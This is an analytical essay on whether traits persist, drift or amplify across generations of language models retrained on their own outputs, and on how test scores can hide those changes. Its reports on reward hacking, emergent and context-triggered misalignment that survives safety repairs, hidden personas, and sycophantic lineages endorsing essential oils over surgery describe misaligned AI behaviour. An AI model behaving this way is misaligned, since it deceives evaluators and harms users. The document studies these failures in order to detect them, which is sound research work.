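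Starting points near an attracting slow manifold also fall into groups called stable fibres, whose members rapidly converge onto the same path along the manifold. In the honesty example, each group consists of all lineages with the same disposition, whatever their scores. A push to the score alone leaves a lineage in its group, so after a few generations it develops as it would have without the push. A larger push to the score would not show whether the disposition is stable either, because the lineage would still be in the same group.

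The theorem concerns smooth equations in continuous time, while a lineage moves in noisy jumps, so here the theorem is only an illustration. It still helps explain why a well-calibrated test doesn't show that the lineage is at rest. *Computing Slow Manifolds of Saddle Type* (2012) notes that trajectories often spend most of their time following stable slow manifolds. In the example, the score will therefore agree with the disposition almost every time anyone checks, including throughout the 300 generations in which both are falling.

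Early recovery can also mislead in ecological models, which are a less artificial case. In *A potential role for rare species in ecosystem dynamics*, Säterberg, Jonsson and colleagues (2019) applied small temporary disturbances to equations for many interacting species. Right after a disturbance, the typical rate of return is the average, across species, of each species' equilibrium density multiplied by the strength of competition within that species. If this competition is about equally strong in every species, the common species contribute most to the average. The rate of the final stage of recovery, however, depends mainly on the rarest species, at least when the community is close to instability.

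For example, if two species don't interact, and one recovers at a rate of 1 per year and the other at 0.01, their average rate is about 0.5 at the start and the final rate is 0.01. After five years, the faster species has recovered from more than 99% of its displacement and the slower one from about 5%.

Säterberg and colleagues then simulated seven real food webs, with 100 versions of each. The initial return rate often correlated with the density of the most common species, while later rates depended increasingly on the rare ones. In a second family of networks, where competition differed from species to species, density did not predict the initial rate, so the lesson for lineages is not about rarity itself. All of this is theory and simulation, but it shows that early and late return rates can depend on different parts of one system, so an experimenter can't get the late rate by measuring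 the early one more precisely.

### A score with no room to move

The score can also fail by saturating. Suppose a test is easy enough that any reasonably honest model passes nearly every question, and the score depends on the disposition through

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−20 · (d − 0.3))).

This is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the top and steepest at d = 0.3. Suppose the disposition starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.01 every generation.

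| Generation | Disposition | Score | Expected failures in 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | less than 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.998 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 2 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 12 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 88 |

The disposition falls at the same pace throughout, but an experiment that stops at generation 30 shows a loss of under two points on the test. One that runs to generation 60 shows a sudden collapse in the score, and the researchers may well search generation 40 for its cause. The plateau comes entirely from how the test score depends on the disposition, so no saddle or ghost slows the lineage down.

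Recovery tests on such a curve also mislead even when the disturbance does change the disposition. A push that lowers the disposition from 0.80 to 0.70 lowers the score by only 0.0003, so the lineage seems to have resisted the push. A push from 0.80 to 0.35 lowers the score to 0.73. If the following generations bring the disposition back only to 0.50, the score returns to 0.98, regaining 93% of its loss although the disposition has regained only a third.

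In principle, one can calculate the disposition d from the pass rate s. The log-odds of passing, ln(s/(1 − s)), equals 20 · (d − 0.3), so it falls by 0.2 every generation from the start. In practice, the model at generation 0 fails about one question in 22,000, and a few hundred answers are too few to estimate such a rate. Harder questions, which a model with a disposition of 0.8 fails fairly often, would require far fewer answers.

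### Repairs that reach one test and miss another

The best-known case in trained models concerns reward hacking, in which a model collects a high reward in training without doing the task properly. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat in real coding environments also became misaligned in ways unrelated to coding. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that this misalignment appeared on six evaluations, including tests for sabotage and for pretending to be aligned.

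The researchers then tried to repair the models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard form of safety training, on chat-like prompts. According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misalignment fell to zero on chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on agentic evaluations, where the model carries out tasks instead of just answering. Someone who tracked only the chat score would have recorded a full recovery.

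The 70% figure is the top of a range, and the repair came from a training stage that the developers chose, not from a loop running on its own. The result shows that two measures of the same model can diverge after a single repair. It doesn't show whether the remaining misalignment would fade, persist or grow over further generations.

In a smaller test, Dubiński and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on code with undisclosed security flaws, which makes models give misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. Then they trained the models further on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. They asked every model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and collected 100 answers to each question. They did three training runs per condition.

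After 10,000 conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers and scored about as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. When the researchers told it to format its reply as a Python string, which resembles the coding data, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned. That is about ten times the rate without the instruction, but only about ten answers in 2,400, concentrated in two of the eight questions. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, as did DeepSeek-V3.1, even after about 43,000 conversations.

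For GPT-4o, at least, the repair seems to have removed most of the hidden misalignment as well. The widest gap between misalignment with and without the same coding instruction comes from a related experiment that had no separate repair stage. After training on a single mixture of 90% flawed code and 10% helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 25% of the time with the instruction and less than 0.4% of the time without it.

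Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad data shifts the model's behaviour in general and also ties some of the bad behaviour to features of the training context. Benign data reverses the general shift but may not erase the behaviour tied to context. Kaplan found a comparable split between two settings of one model. Training on data that was three-quarters harmful changed the model's self-interest score by −1.2 points with step-by-step reasoning on and by −30.4 points with it off.

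If this account is right, a training loop should restore behaviour mainly in the contexts that its own prompts cover. In Roe and colleagues' loop, for instance, the data never include the models' behaviour when writing code. A restart design resets that behaviour in every generation, apart from side effects of the training, but in a continual design it could drift for many generations without affecting the score.

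### A pull towards pretraining

Other experiments do find a restoring force, but it pulls models away from their fine-tuned behaviour. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that language models are elastic, meaning that further training after fine-tuning easily moves them back towards their pretrained distribution, the behaviour they first learned from a huge body of text.

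To test for what they call resistance, they fine-tuned Llama models on three equal portions of a dataset and saved a checkpoint after each. They then trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones (backwards) and earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones (forwards). Training backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. For Llama2-7B on a general instruction dataset, the losses were 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards, but some other pairs were nearly tied, such as 0.1719 and 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are, so a lower loss may partly mean that the earlier checkpoints produced more predictable text.

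Their test for rebound is closer to inferring stability from quick recovery. They trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The scores dropped fast and then levelled off. Any steady approach to a new target starts fast and then slows, so this pattern is weak evidence for elasticity. But the models with more positive training also ended up with worse scores after the negative training, and a simple approach to a common target would not reverse the models' order.

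Ji and colleagues also reversed the order on the film reviews, with negative examples first and positive ones second, and found the same pattern. Either a good or a bad score can therefore rebound quickly after training in the opposite direction. Under elasticity, a good score's quick return is not evidence that it will last.

Their theory also predicts a separation of timescales. Suppose a model has learned from two datasets, one k times as large as the other, and then receives a little training on a third. Under the theory's assumptions, the model's fit to the smaller dataset changes about k times as fast as its fit to the larger one, up to a constant factor. Pretraining datasets are far larger than alignment datasets, so further training would change habits from alignment much faster than habits from pretraining. The proof assumes that the data follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution,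 and the researchers name this assumption as the main theoretical limitation.

The models in these experiments moved back only because the researchers trained them on opposite examples. Neither this work nor the experiments on misalignment followed a chain of generations, so there could be a slow drift behind a recovered score, though nobody has yet demonstrated one in either set of experiments.

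### What a recovery test would have to displace

There are two good replies to these objections to recovery tests. A disposition is a tendency across contexts, so if behaviour recovers in enough different contexts, little of the disposition can have failed to recover. And if the experimenter displaces the disposition itself, its return is direct evidence of a restoring force.

In the two-variable model, if the disposition is lowered from 0.80 to 0.50 and the score is left unchanged, the score falls to about 0.505 within three generations, and by generation 20 both are at 0.48. A loop that restored the trait to 0.80, halving the displacement each generation, would bring the disposition back to within 0.001 of 0.80 after ten generations. The model's loop lets the disposition drift, even though the score recovered quickly when only the score was pushed.

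The direction in which a displaced lineage moves is better evidence of stability than its distance from a control. Even in the drifting loop, the gap between the displaced lineage and an undisturbed one shrinks from 0.30 to 0.25 over 20 generations, because both are heading for 0.40. A displaced lineage that climbs back toward 0.80 would be evidence of a restoring force there.

Ecologists already choose which variables to disturb when they test recovery. *Co‐adaptation impacts the robustness of predator–prey dynamics against perturbations* describes simulations that disturb all the variables, only the nutrients and biomasses, or only the species' traits. A census would measure biomass, while the traits shape how the species interact, so disturbing them separately helps distinguish a recovery in numbers from a recovery in traits. *Quantifying the impact of ecological memory on the dynamics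 of interacting communities* treats the strongest disturbance a community can recover from and the time it takes to return as separate quantities. For a lineage too, as with escape over a barrier, the strongest disturbance it can recover from cannot be inferred from how quickly it recovers.

For a lineage, the displacement would have to change the tendency in many contexts, including some that the loop's prompts don't cover. To displace honesty, for instance, an experimenter could add dishonest examples from advice, code review and multi-step tasks, then check that the model has also become less honest in situations the examples don't include. The tests must be hard enough that the model scores below the maximum both before and after the displacement. Altering the weights is enough in a continual design, but in a restart design the next generation doesn't inherit them, so the displacement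 has to be in the dataset that is passed down.

Even a wide set of tests can miss a disposition that appears only under certain cues. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on data containing a hidden Hitler persona, under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without an instruction like this, most of the models hardly ever claimed to be Hitler, but the persona came back in some of them when they were instructed never to adopt unexpected characters. The researchers consider it unlikely that anyone who hasn't seen the bad training data would guess such cues. An experimenter who displaces a lineage on purpose has seen that data and can test for the cues it contains, but has no such data to consult when the lineage drifts by itself.

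## What have experiments on trained lineages found?

Researchers have begun to track traits through chains of trained language models, though none of the experiments below runs much beyond 20 generations. The broadest is by Roe and colleagues, who scored more than 1,000 models. They gave each lineage one of seven traits: bliss (a mystical, gushing tone), luck (superstitious optimism), hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, gloom about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment (instilled with examples of reckless financial advice). GPT-4o-mini judged each model's answers to 12 questions per trait, scoring them from 1 to 100 separately for the trait and for coherence.

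### Traits that hold or fade

Many of the lineages combined a restart design with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Most traits in these lineages either faded or held steady. In the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the bliss trait stayed roughly level when each generation trained on 250 or 1,000 answers from its predecessor. With enough seed examples, the trait lasted at least 20 generations.

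In a second set of experiments, the models wrote documents instead of answers, starting from phrases such as "Teenager wins national science competition". This imitates, on a tiny scale, future models learning from a web full of machine-written text. There were 270 such trials, covering three of the traits, and the trait grew in 12 of them.

A trait counts as having "grown" if it is at least 15 points above its starting level in any generation from the fourth on. A lineage gaining a steady 0.7 points per generation would be up 14 points at generation 20 and would not meet the threshold until generation 22. In a run of six generations, even a gain of 2.4 points per generation would go uncounted, and a lineage that starts above 85 can never qualify. A single noisy generation can also make a trait count as having grown when it hasn't.

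There is no matching rule for decline. A trait counts as maintained if its score stays "roughly constant". The rule suits the researchers' main worry, that traits might grow out of control, but a lineage that meets it may still be changing.

The paper's title describes iterative fine-tuning as "mostly idempotent". An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, as with rounding to a whole number. If something changes a rounded 4 to a 5, rounding again will not change it back. Taken literally, the title therefore describes an inert loop, not an attractor.

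The effect of dataset size also fits the copying model, which does not require a basin of attraction. A stricter test would check whether the relaxation time grows in proportion to the number of examples. Roe and colleagues plot the scores but do not estimate decay rates from them.

### The rare rises

In supervised training, growth depended on small details of the setup. Luck grew in Qwen3-4B-Instruct with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per generation, but with 26 seed examples it fell to almost nothing by generation 6.

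Roe and colleagues then repeated the runs that had amplified. They kept the seed model and settings but changed the random seeds, which control how answers are sampled and the order of training. In the cases they highlight, amplification came back in 0 of 10 replicas for luck and 5 of 10 for sycophancy. Across all such replications, it came back in 43 of 170. When they also retrained the seed model, the figure was 1 in 170.

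The last figure is weak evidence about the loop itself. The researchers had deliberately used the smallest seed datasets that would produce a given trait score, and for hopelessness the score rises very steeply with the number of examples. With 14 examples the seed model just passes a score of 5, with 16 it passes 40, and with 18 it passes 80. A retrained seed model therefore often didn't acquire the trait, so the loop had nothing to amplify.

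The 43 in 170 is more informative, because these lineages did start from the same model. For hopelessness, 20 of 30 replicas amplified and 10 did not. In the original runs, some lineages climbed to scores of 83 to 99 or more, while others with slightly different seed datasets fell back to the untrained model's score of about 2 to 5. Lineages behave this way near an unstable point, where the direction each one takes depends on chance. The high and low ends then look like two attractors, each with its own basin.

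The judge's scale also saturates at both ends. At the high end, the answers were largely incoherent. Hopeless Llama models apologised repeatedly, and lucky Qwen models wrote little except emojis. Roe and colleagues argue that this incoherence is a natural deterrent, since people would notice such a model. Sycophancy was the worrying exception in supervised training, where the amplified models stayed fluent on the surface while praising users for plans such as replacing surgery with essential oils.

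### Preference training, with and without restarts

Roe and colleagues got a different result with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. They took the chosen answers from the latest model in the lineage and the rejected ones from the original model, which simulates users who keep preferring the newest model's style.

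When the researchers trained models continually, with each generation starting from the previous one, the traits of luck and bliss grew reliably and in some runs reached an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. When the researchers restarted every generation from the original model, the traits mostly stayed near that model's level. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and its scores stopped rising after the second generation.

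Continuing from the predecessor's weights does not seem to explain by itself why traits grow. The researchers found no significant growth when they ran the document experiment in a continual design. Hopelessness under supervised training also behaved much the same with either design. Replicas that reused the seed model amplified in 16 of 30 cases when each generation continued from the last, compared with 20 of 30 when each restarted.

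| Training | Each generation restarts | Each generation continues |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the predecessor (answers or documents) | Traits mostly hold or fade, with rare and fragile rises | No significant growth with documents; hopelessness much as with restarts |
| Preferring the predecessor's answers to the original model's | Mostly no growth; in one aggressive setting a rise that stops after two generations | Reliable growth for luck and bliss, less for misanthropy, very little for misalignment |

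Reliable growth therefore seems to need both a push in one direction and a lineage that keeps what it gains. A rough model shows why. Let x be the height of the trait above the original model's level, and suppose that one round of preference training raises the trait by half the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. Since the rejected answers come from the original model, that difference is x. The two designs then follow

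continual: x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5 · x(t)

restart: x(t+1) = 0 + 0.5 · x(t).

The push is the same in the continual and restart designs. In the continual design, a trait that starts 2 points above the original model is 6.75 points above it after three generations and 51 points above it after eight. In the restart design, it is 0.25 points above after three generations. The continual lineage has an early plateau of the kind expected near a saddle. The trait gains less than 5 points in the first three generations, which a noisy judge could easily miss.

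The rough model doesn't cover one continual variant, in which the rejected answers came from two generations back, so the difference was only the latest gain. Under the model, those gains would halve each time and die out, but luck still grew reliably.

### Was anything pushing?

If a push matters this much, some traits may be stable only because nothing acted on them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied this possibility in single training runs. They tracked the stances of Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, with 50 questions per topic. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral.

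Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances quickly. Fine-tuning Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Later preference training on two datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, changed them much less.

Bhatia and colleagues call the later change minimal, which slightly understates it. Across three topics and three training methods, most shifts with UltraFeedback were 0.2 or smaller, but SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO, raised support on climate change by 0.27. Still, it looks as if supervised training fixed the models' values and preference training could barely move them.

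The researchers suspected the data, because the chosen and rejected answers in both datasets differ mostly in style, such as length and tone, and take similar stances. So they made a dataset with a strong contrast in stance. For each of 9,453 prompts, a larger model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. The researchers then made two versions of the dataset, one with the supporting answers as the chosen ones and the other with the opposing answers as the chosen ones.

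DPO with supportive answers chosen raised Llama-3-3B's probability of supporting immigration by 0.53. The model's values could therefore have changed earlier, at least in that direction, but the ordinary data had not changed them. With opposing answers chosen, the model shifted only partway, which suggests some resistance to data that contradict what it already does.

The other two methods moved the model much less on the same data. SimPO raised support by 0.15. It trains the model toward a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected answers, and once the model reaches that margin, there is little left to train on. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains the model to earn high scores from a separate reward model, changed support by 0.00 when the data favoured support and by −0.02 when they did not.

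PPO includes a penalty for departing from the model that training started with. When Bhatia and colleagues weakened this penalty, the values moved more. The penalty is a restoring force in the full sense, and it is unusually clear because it is an explicit term in the equation that researchers can reduce.

A flat line in a stance can therefore mean that training put no pressure on it, that the pressure stopped early, or that something counteracted the pressure. In a lineage, the effect of a penalty also depends on which model it measures change from. DPO ties the model to a reference model too, and Roe and colleagues reset that reference to whichever model a generation starts from. The reference is always the original model in a restart design, but it moves with the lineage in a continual design, so there the penalty limits the change in each generation but not the total change. If the penalty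 allowed 3 points of change per generation, a restarting lineage could never be more than 3 points from the original, while a continual one could be 60 points away after 20 generations.

### How far a restarting lineage can go

Perhaps restarting explains most of the plateaus, because each generation can only get as far from the original model as one round of training takes it. That distance was short in the preference experiments, because each round after the seed round used a small learning rate and one pass through the data, which was between 40 and 160 pairs in most runs.

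A longer round of training can change a model much more. In the restart experiment of Guo and colleagues, each generation trained on its 50,000 passages three times. On a fixed list of 200 English verbs, the share of regular forms rose from 0.62 in the starting text to 0.87 at generation 10, without a plateau. Rare irregular forms became regular first, and by generation 3 "wrung" had become "wringed". Restarting resets the weights, but the changes can pass to the next generation through the text.

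In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between form and meaning had fallen to nearly the same value by generation 10 whether the starting text was natural or artificial. They also take this as a sign of convergence, consistent with both lineages approaching the model's own bias.

The gap shrank from 0.11 to 0.02, but the natural-text lineages had not yet settled, since they fell from 0.38 to 0.31 between generations 7 and 10. Lineages can move closer together long before they settle, as they do when they approach a ghost.

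Even the lineages that the quality filter sustained may not have stabilized. Their correlation peaked at 0.51 at generation 5 and was 0.48 at generation 10. This small drop may be noise or the start of a slow decline.

### An owl passed on through numbers

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured a slow decline more closely in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They built on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. Earlier work had shown this for a single training step.

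The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples in which every answer named the owl. This teacher then continued 30,000 number sequences, and a filter removed any output that contained letters. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining outputs, had it continue number sequences, and used those to train the next fresh copy. They repeated this for ten generations, and only the teacher was trained on the word "owl".

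To test whether the preference for owls survived, researchers asked each model 20 questions that called for choosing an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. The three teachers mentioned owls in every answer, while the original model mentioned them in none of its 300 answers. Across the three lineages combined, owls appeared in 55.6% of answers at generation 1 and 21.1% at generation 10.

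They also probed the models' activations, which are the numbers a network computes as it reads a text. They measured how far each teacher's activations had moved from the original model's, on average, and in which direction. They then measured how far the later models' activations had moved in that direction. For each lineage, they calculated the direction using only the other two lineages' teachers.

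The trait lasted much better on this measure. In the layer the researchers mainly used, the three lineages had 0.71 to 0.80 of their teachers' values at generation 1 and still had about 0.58 at generation 10. An early layer kept less, about 0.47. Every generation started from the original weights, so each new copy had to acquire this displacement again from the numbers.

The two measures disagreed completely when the researchers removed the default system prompt, a short instruction that comes before the user's question. At generation 10, none of the 180 answers mentioned an owl, yet the probe was positive on all 20 questions in every lineage. The teachers mentioned owls in about 80% of their answers without the prompt, so the questions could still bring out the preference.

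This split was already present at generation 1, when only 2 of 180 answers without the prompt mentioned an owl. All the later models had trained on numbers with the default prompt present, and Vo and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the preference became tied to that prompt.

A probe value can be positive even when a model has no owl preference. In a control lineage, the filter removed nearly all of the teacher's output, and the preference never reached the next generation. With the default prompt, the later models still had 15% to 18% of their teacher's probe value. So, as a stronger test, the researchers took the direction in which a generation-10 model differed from the original model and added it to the original model's activations while it answered.

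At the highest reported strength, the original model then mentioned owls in 21% of its answers with the default prompt and 19% without it. Directions from the control lineages had no such effect. So the generation-10 models carried something that can produce the preference, even in the setting where they never showed it. Here a large part of the internal change can remain when the score is zero, whereas in the honesty example the score recovered while the disposition drifted away.

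A single process could also explain why owl mentions fall faster than the internal displacement. If the chance of mentioning an owl rises steeply with displacement, as on part of an S-shaped curve, a modest loss of displacement can cause a large drop in owl mentions.

The three lineages are also atypical. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seeds. All eight mentioned owls every time, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. They chose two of the three lineages' teachers because much of their output passed. The amount of data matters. When they cut one lineage's first training set to 444 examples, the next model's owl rate on an older set of questions fell from 37% to 4%. The slow decay was therefore observed in lineages where the trait had already survived the step most likely to eliminate it.

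### Slow decay or a floor

From generation 1 on, the probe's values closely follow a power law, with the value at generation k proportional to k^(−0.11). Vo and colleagues fitted this curve to the first seven generations, and its predictions for the next three were within 0.002 of the measured values. The value falls by about 7% each time k doubles. If the curve continued, the value would be 51% of the teacher's at generation 30 and 45% at generation 100.

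The relaxation time of a power law grows as the curve flattens. At generation k, the value falls by a fraction of about 0.11/k per generation, so its relaxation time is about 9 times k, or roughly 90 generations at generation 10 and 900 at generation 100. On this curve, the value would not fall to half its generation-10 level until about generation 5,450, but it would keep falling towards zero, with no attractor above zero.

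A curve that really does level off can look almost the same. Suppose the value is

0.56 + 0.181 · 0.76^(k−1),

which falls towards a floor of 0.56 with a relaxation time of less than four generations. The table compares the two curves with the measurements.

| Generation | 8 | 9 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.587 | 0.583 | 0.575 | – | – |
| Power law | 0.589 | 0.582 | 0.575 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
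| Curve with a floor | 0.587 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The power law deserves some credit because it predicted the last three values, whereas the numbers in the second curve were chosen with those values in view. Even so, the curves agree to within 0.002 where there are measurements, and they differ by 0.11 at generation 100.

For the behaviour, however, Vo and colleagues found that a decay to a floor of 23% fit slightly better than a steady exponential decay to zero. The Akaike information criterion, which weighs closeness of fit against the number of parameters, was −68.0 with the floor and −64.2 without it (lower is better). At generation 30, the exponential curve gives an owl rate of about 3%, while the curve with a floor still gives 23%.

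The researchers present the floor only as a hypothesis. The ten points come from three selected lineages, and they are not independent evidence because each generation depends on the one before. The researchers also state that ten generations cannot distinguish a floor from slow decay to zero: "Decay slow enough mimics a floor at any depth we could run."

Theory also doesn't settle whether the trait persists. An earlier proof about subliminal learning shows that a small enough step of imitation, taken from a shared starting model, cannot move the student away from its teacher, as measured by the teacher's training objective. Vo and colleagues use this to explain why some of the trait survives each step. But the trait can still approach zero over many steps, even if a positive share survives each one.

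### Fixed points or slow copies

The best evidence for a real fixed point comes from training that pushes a trait in one direction but restarts each generation from the original model. In the one preference experiment by Roe and colleagues in which a restarting lineage's scores rose, the preference for the newer answers persisted after the second generation, but the scores stopped rising. In a slow departure, they would have kept rising. The lineage seems to have reached the level at which one round of training from the original model reproduces the trait at the same strength. This level is probably an attractor of the whole recipe, including the restart, so the result is only weak evidence about what would happen if the developers stopped restarting.

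The 20-generation plateau in bliss is harder to explain. It may also be a fixed point. Restarting can't be the only reason that imitation fails to amplify traits, because traits did not grow in the continual document runs either. The plateau does rule out some kinds of slow change. If bliss started 60 points above the original model's level and lost 1.5% of that gap per generation, as the owl probe did between generations 5 and 10, it would fall about 16 points in 20 generations, which the judge should be able to detect. A loss of 0.3% per generation would lower it by less than 4 points and would look flat.

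Such a slow loss is plausible. In the bliss lineages, the training answers show the trait explicitly, while the owl preference had to pass through lists of numbers, and a trait should fade more slowly when it is easier to copy. Larger datasets also preserved bliss better. Supervised training only fits each model to its predecessor, so nothing obvious would restore a weakened trait to its earlier strength.

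Slow copying is therefore the simpler explanation for this plateau, because it doesn't require a force that no one has yet observed. This explanation would be wrong if a deliberately weakened bliss lineage climbed back to its old level, but none of these experiments changed a lineage partway through to test this.

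## Can standard scores look healthy while the model changes underneath?

Developers watch standard scores, such as benchmark accuracy, average ratings and perplexity, and few search a model's activations for a specific concept such as owls. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 25 means the model was, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely ones.

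A score can look healthy while the model changes because it doesn't measure the change, responds to it late, or improves before it falls. If the score doesn't measure the change, running the lineage for longer won't help unless the change spreads to something the score covers. If the score responds late, a longer run will reveal the change. A score that improves for a few generations and then falls is the most misleading in a short experiment, because researchers will mistake the early improvement for progress.

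### What an average leaves out

Most standard scores are averages over many cases, and common cases dominate them. Perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p(i)),

where p(i) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of N tokens in the test. Suppose that 99% of these tokens are common ones with a probability of 0.05 each, and 1% are rare ones with a probability of 0.001. The perplexity is 20.8. After some rounds of self-training, the common tokens have a probability of 0.06 and the rare ones 0.0001. The model is now ten times less likely to write any of the rare words, yet its perplexity has improved to 17.8.

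Perplexity tends to reveal the loss of rare cases late. Because it depends on the logarithm of each token's probability, it would rise without limit as the probability of the rare tokens approached zero, but that probability would have to fall to about one in 70 billion before perplexity climbed back to 20.8. Accuracy may barely change. If rare cases make up 1% of a test, a model that fails every one of them loses at most one percentage point, and a small gain on the common cases hides even that.

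Trained lineages lose rare patterns faster. Guo and colleagues sorted 50 grammatical constructions by how often they occur. After ten generations without filtering, the rarest quarter had kept 32% of its variety, while the most common quarter had kept 88%. *SynthSentry* (2026), which describes a method for finding machine-written text in training data, cites theoretical work in which retraining removes the tail of rare events instead of reducing all events evenly. The paper concludes that a detector needs a measure sensitive to the tail.

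A separate score for the rare group can mislead too. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained image generators for six rounds on small pools of real and generated pictures of clothing, with random noise added to some of the generated ones. Bags were the rare group. After the last round, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their reference share. The noise had pushed other items across the category's loose boundary and moved actual bags away from its centre. The gains at the edge made up for the losses at the centre, so the total count didn't reveal the change.

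Averaging over traits can hide changes in the same way. In a preliminary run, Kaplan fine-tuned the model Qwen3.5-9B on subtly harmful medical advice and tested seven dimensions of alignment. The overall share of aligned answers fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the share for self-interest (whether the model passes up chances to gain resources or influence) fell by about 18 points. The 18-point figure probably overstates the effect, because Kaplan picked out this dimension after seeing that it had moved. New questions later gave a drop of 12 points, which was still several times the change in the overall score.

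### Perplexity that improves before it explodes

The clearest example in a language model comes from *Silent Collapse*, by a different Zhang (2026). Zhang repeatedly retrained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on text it had generated and tested it on Wikipedia articles. Besides perplexity, Zhang tracked the entropy of the model's predictions on a fixed set of prompts. Entropy is high when a model spreads probability over many possible next tokens and low when it concentrates it on a few. If Zhang measured entropy in nats, the usual unit, the starting value of 3.48 corresponds to about 32 equally likely choices, 2.12 to about 8, and 0.78 to about 2.

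In a second run, a tenth of the training data in every generation was real text.

| Generation | Perplexity, unregulated run | Entropy, unregulated run | Perplexity, 10% real text | Entropy, 10% real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 |
| 1 | 25.7 | 3.07 | 27.8 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 2.64 | 32.9 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 25.2 | 2.12 | 34.0 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 50.1 | 1.25 | 33.8 | 1.79 |
| 7 | 130.0 | 0.87 | 31.9 | 1.98 |
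| 10 | 208.0 | 0.78 | 29.7 | 2.21 |

If the unregulated run had stopped after three generations, perplexity would have been 18% better than at the start, and the small rise from 23.0 to 25.2 would have looked like noise. One generation later perplexity had doubled, and by generation 10 it was 208.

In the run with real text, stopping early would have led to the opposite mistake. Perplexity got 10% worse in three generations, so anyone who ended the experiment there would have concluded that the model was damaged. But the worsening was transient, and by generation 10 the model predicted real text slightly better than it had at the start.

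Comparing the two recipes at generation 3 would have been more misleading than testing either alone. The unregulated run had lower perplexity (25.2 against 34.0) and healthier-looking entropy (2.12 against 1.71), so the obvious advice would have been to leave out the real text. By generation 10, both rankings had reversed.

The unregulated run also had nearly the same perplexity at generation 1 (25.7) and generation 3 (25.2). Perplexity then fell to 23.0 after generation 1 but rose to 50.1 after generation 3. Perplexity alone is therefore not enough to predict this lineage's next step, so it isn't the lineage's state in the dynamical-systems sense.

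However, Zhang phased in the synthetic text in the paper's other language experiments, which used a smaller model. The planned share was 25% in generation 1, 50% in generation 2, 75% in generation 3 and 100% from then on. Zhang doesn't state the schedule for GPT-2, but it seems to have been the same. With 10% real text, entropy fell to 2.15 in a single generation. In the unregulated run it fell only to 3.07, which would be odd if that run had contained even more synthetic text from the beginning.

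If so, the first three generations of the unregulated run still trained partly on real text, which could explain the better perplexity. The sudden damage at generation 4 coincided with the first fully synthetic dataset, so it may have been a prompt response to losing the real text. The three-generation experiment would still have reached the wrong conclusion, but the run would be only weak evidence that perplexity stays healthy for long under a constant recipe.

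### How early is the warning?

Zhang proposed entropy as an early warning of collapse and tested it on a small model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. The alarm goes off when entropy drops below half its starting value. Collapse counts as visible when perplexity rises above five times its lowest value so far and stays there. Over five runs with different random seeds, the alarm came at a median of generation 4 and visible collapse at a median of generation 6.

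On these definitions, perplexity lags by about two generations. Zhang writes that the alarm came first in all five runs, but the published quartiles (generations 4 to 6 for the alarm, 6 to 6 for the collapse) imply that in at least one run the alarm came no earlier than the collapse. The synthetic text also reached its full share only at generation 4, when the alarm typically went off.

How much warning entropy gives depends on how collapse is defined. In the GPT-2 run, the entropy alarm would have gone off at generation 4, and the run would have met the fivefold rule for collapse at generation 7. But perplexity had already doubled by generation 4, so entropy would have given no lead over a rule based on doubling. Entropy did fall from the first generation on, but it also fell in a third GPT-2 run, where it levelled off at about 2.5 while perplexity improved to about 20. At generation 2,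 the lineage that later collapsed had an entropy of 2.64, which did not distinguish it from the healthy one.

A drop in entropy can also be a false alarm. With 10% real text, GPT-2's entropy was below half its starting value at generations 2 and 3, then recovered along with perplexity.

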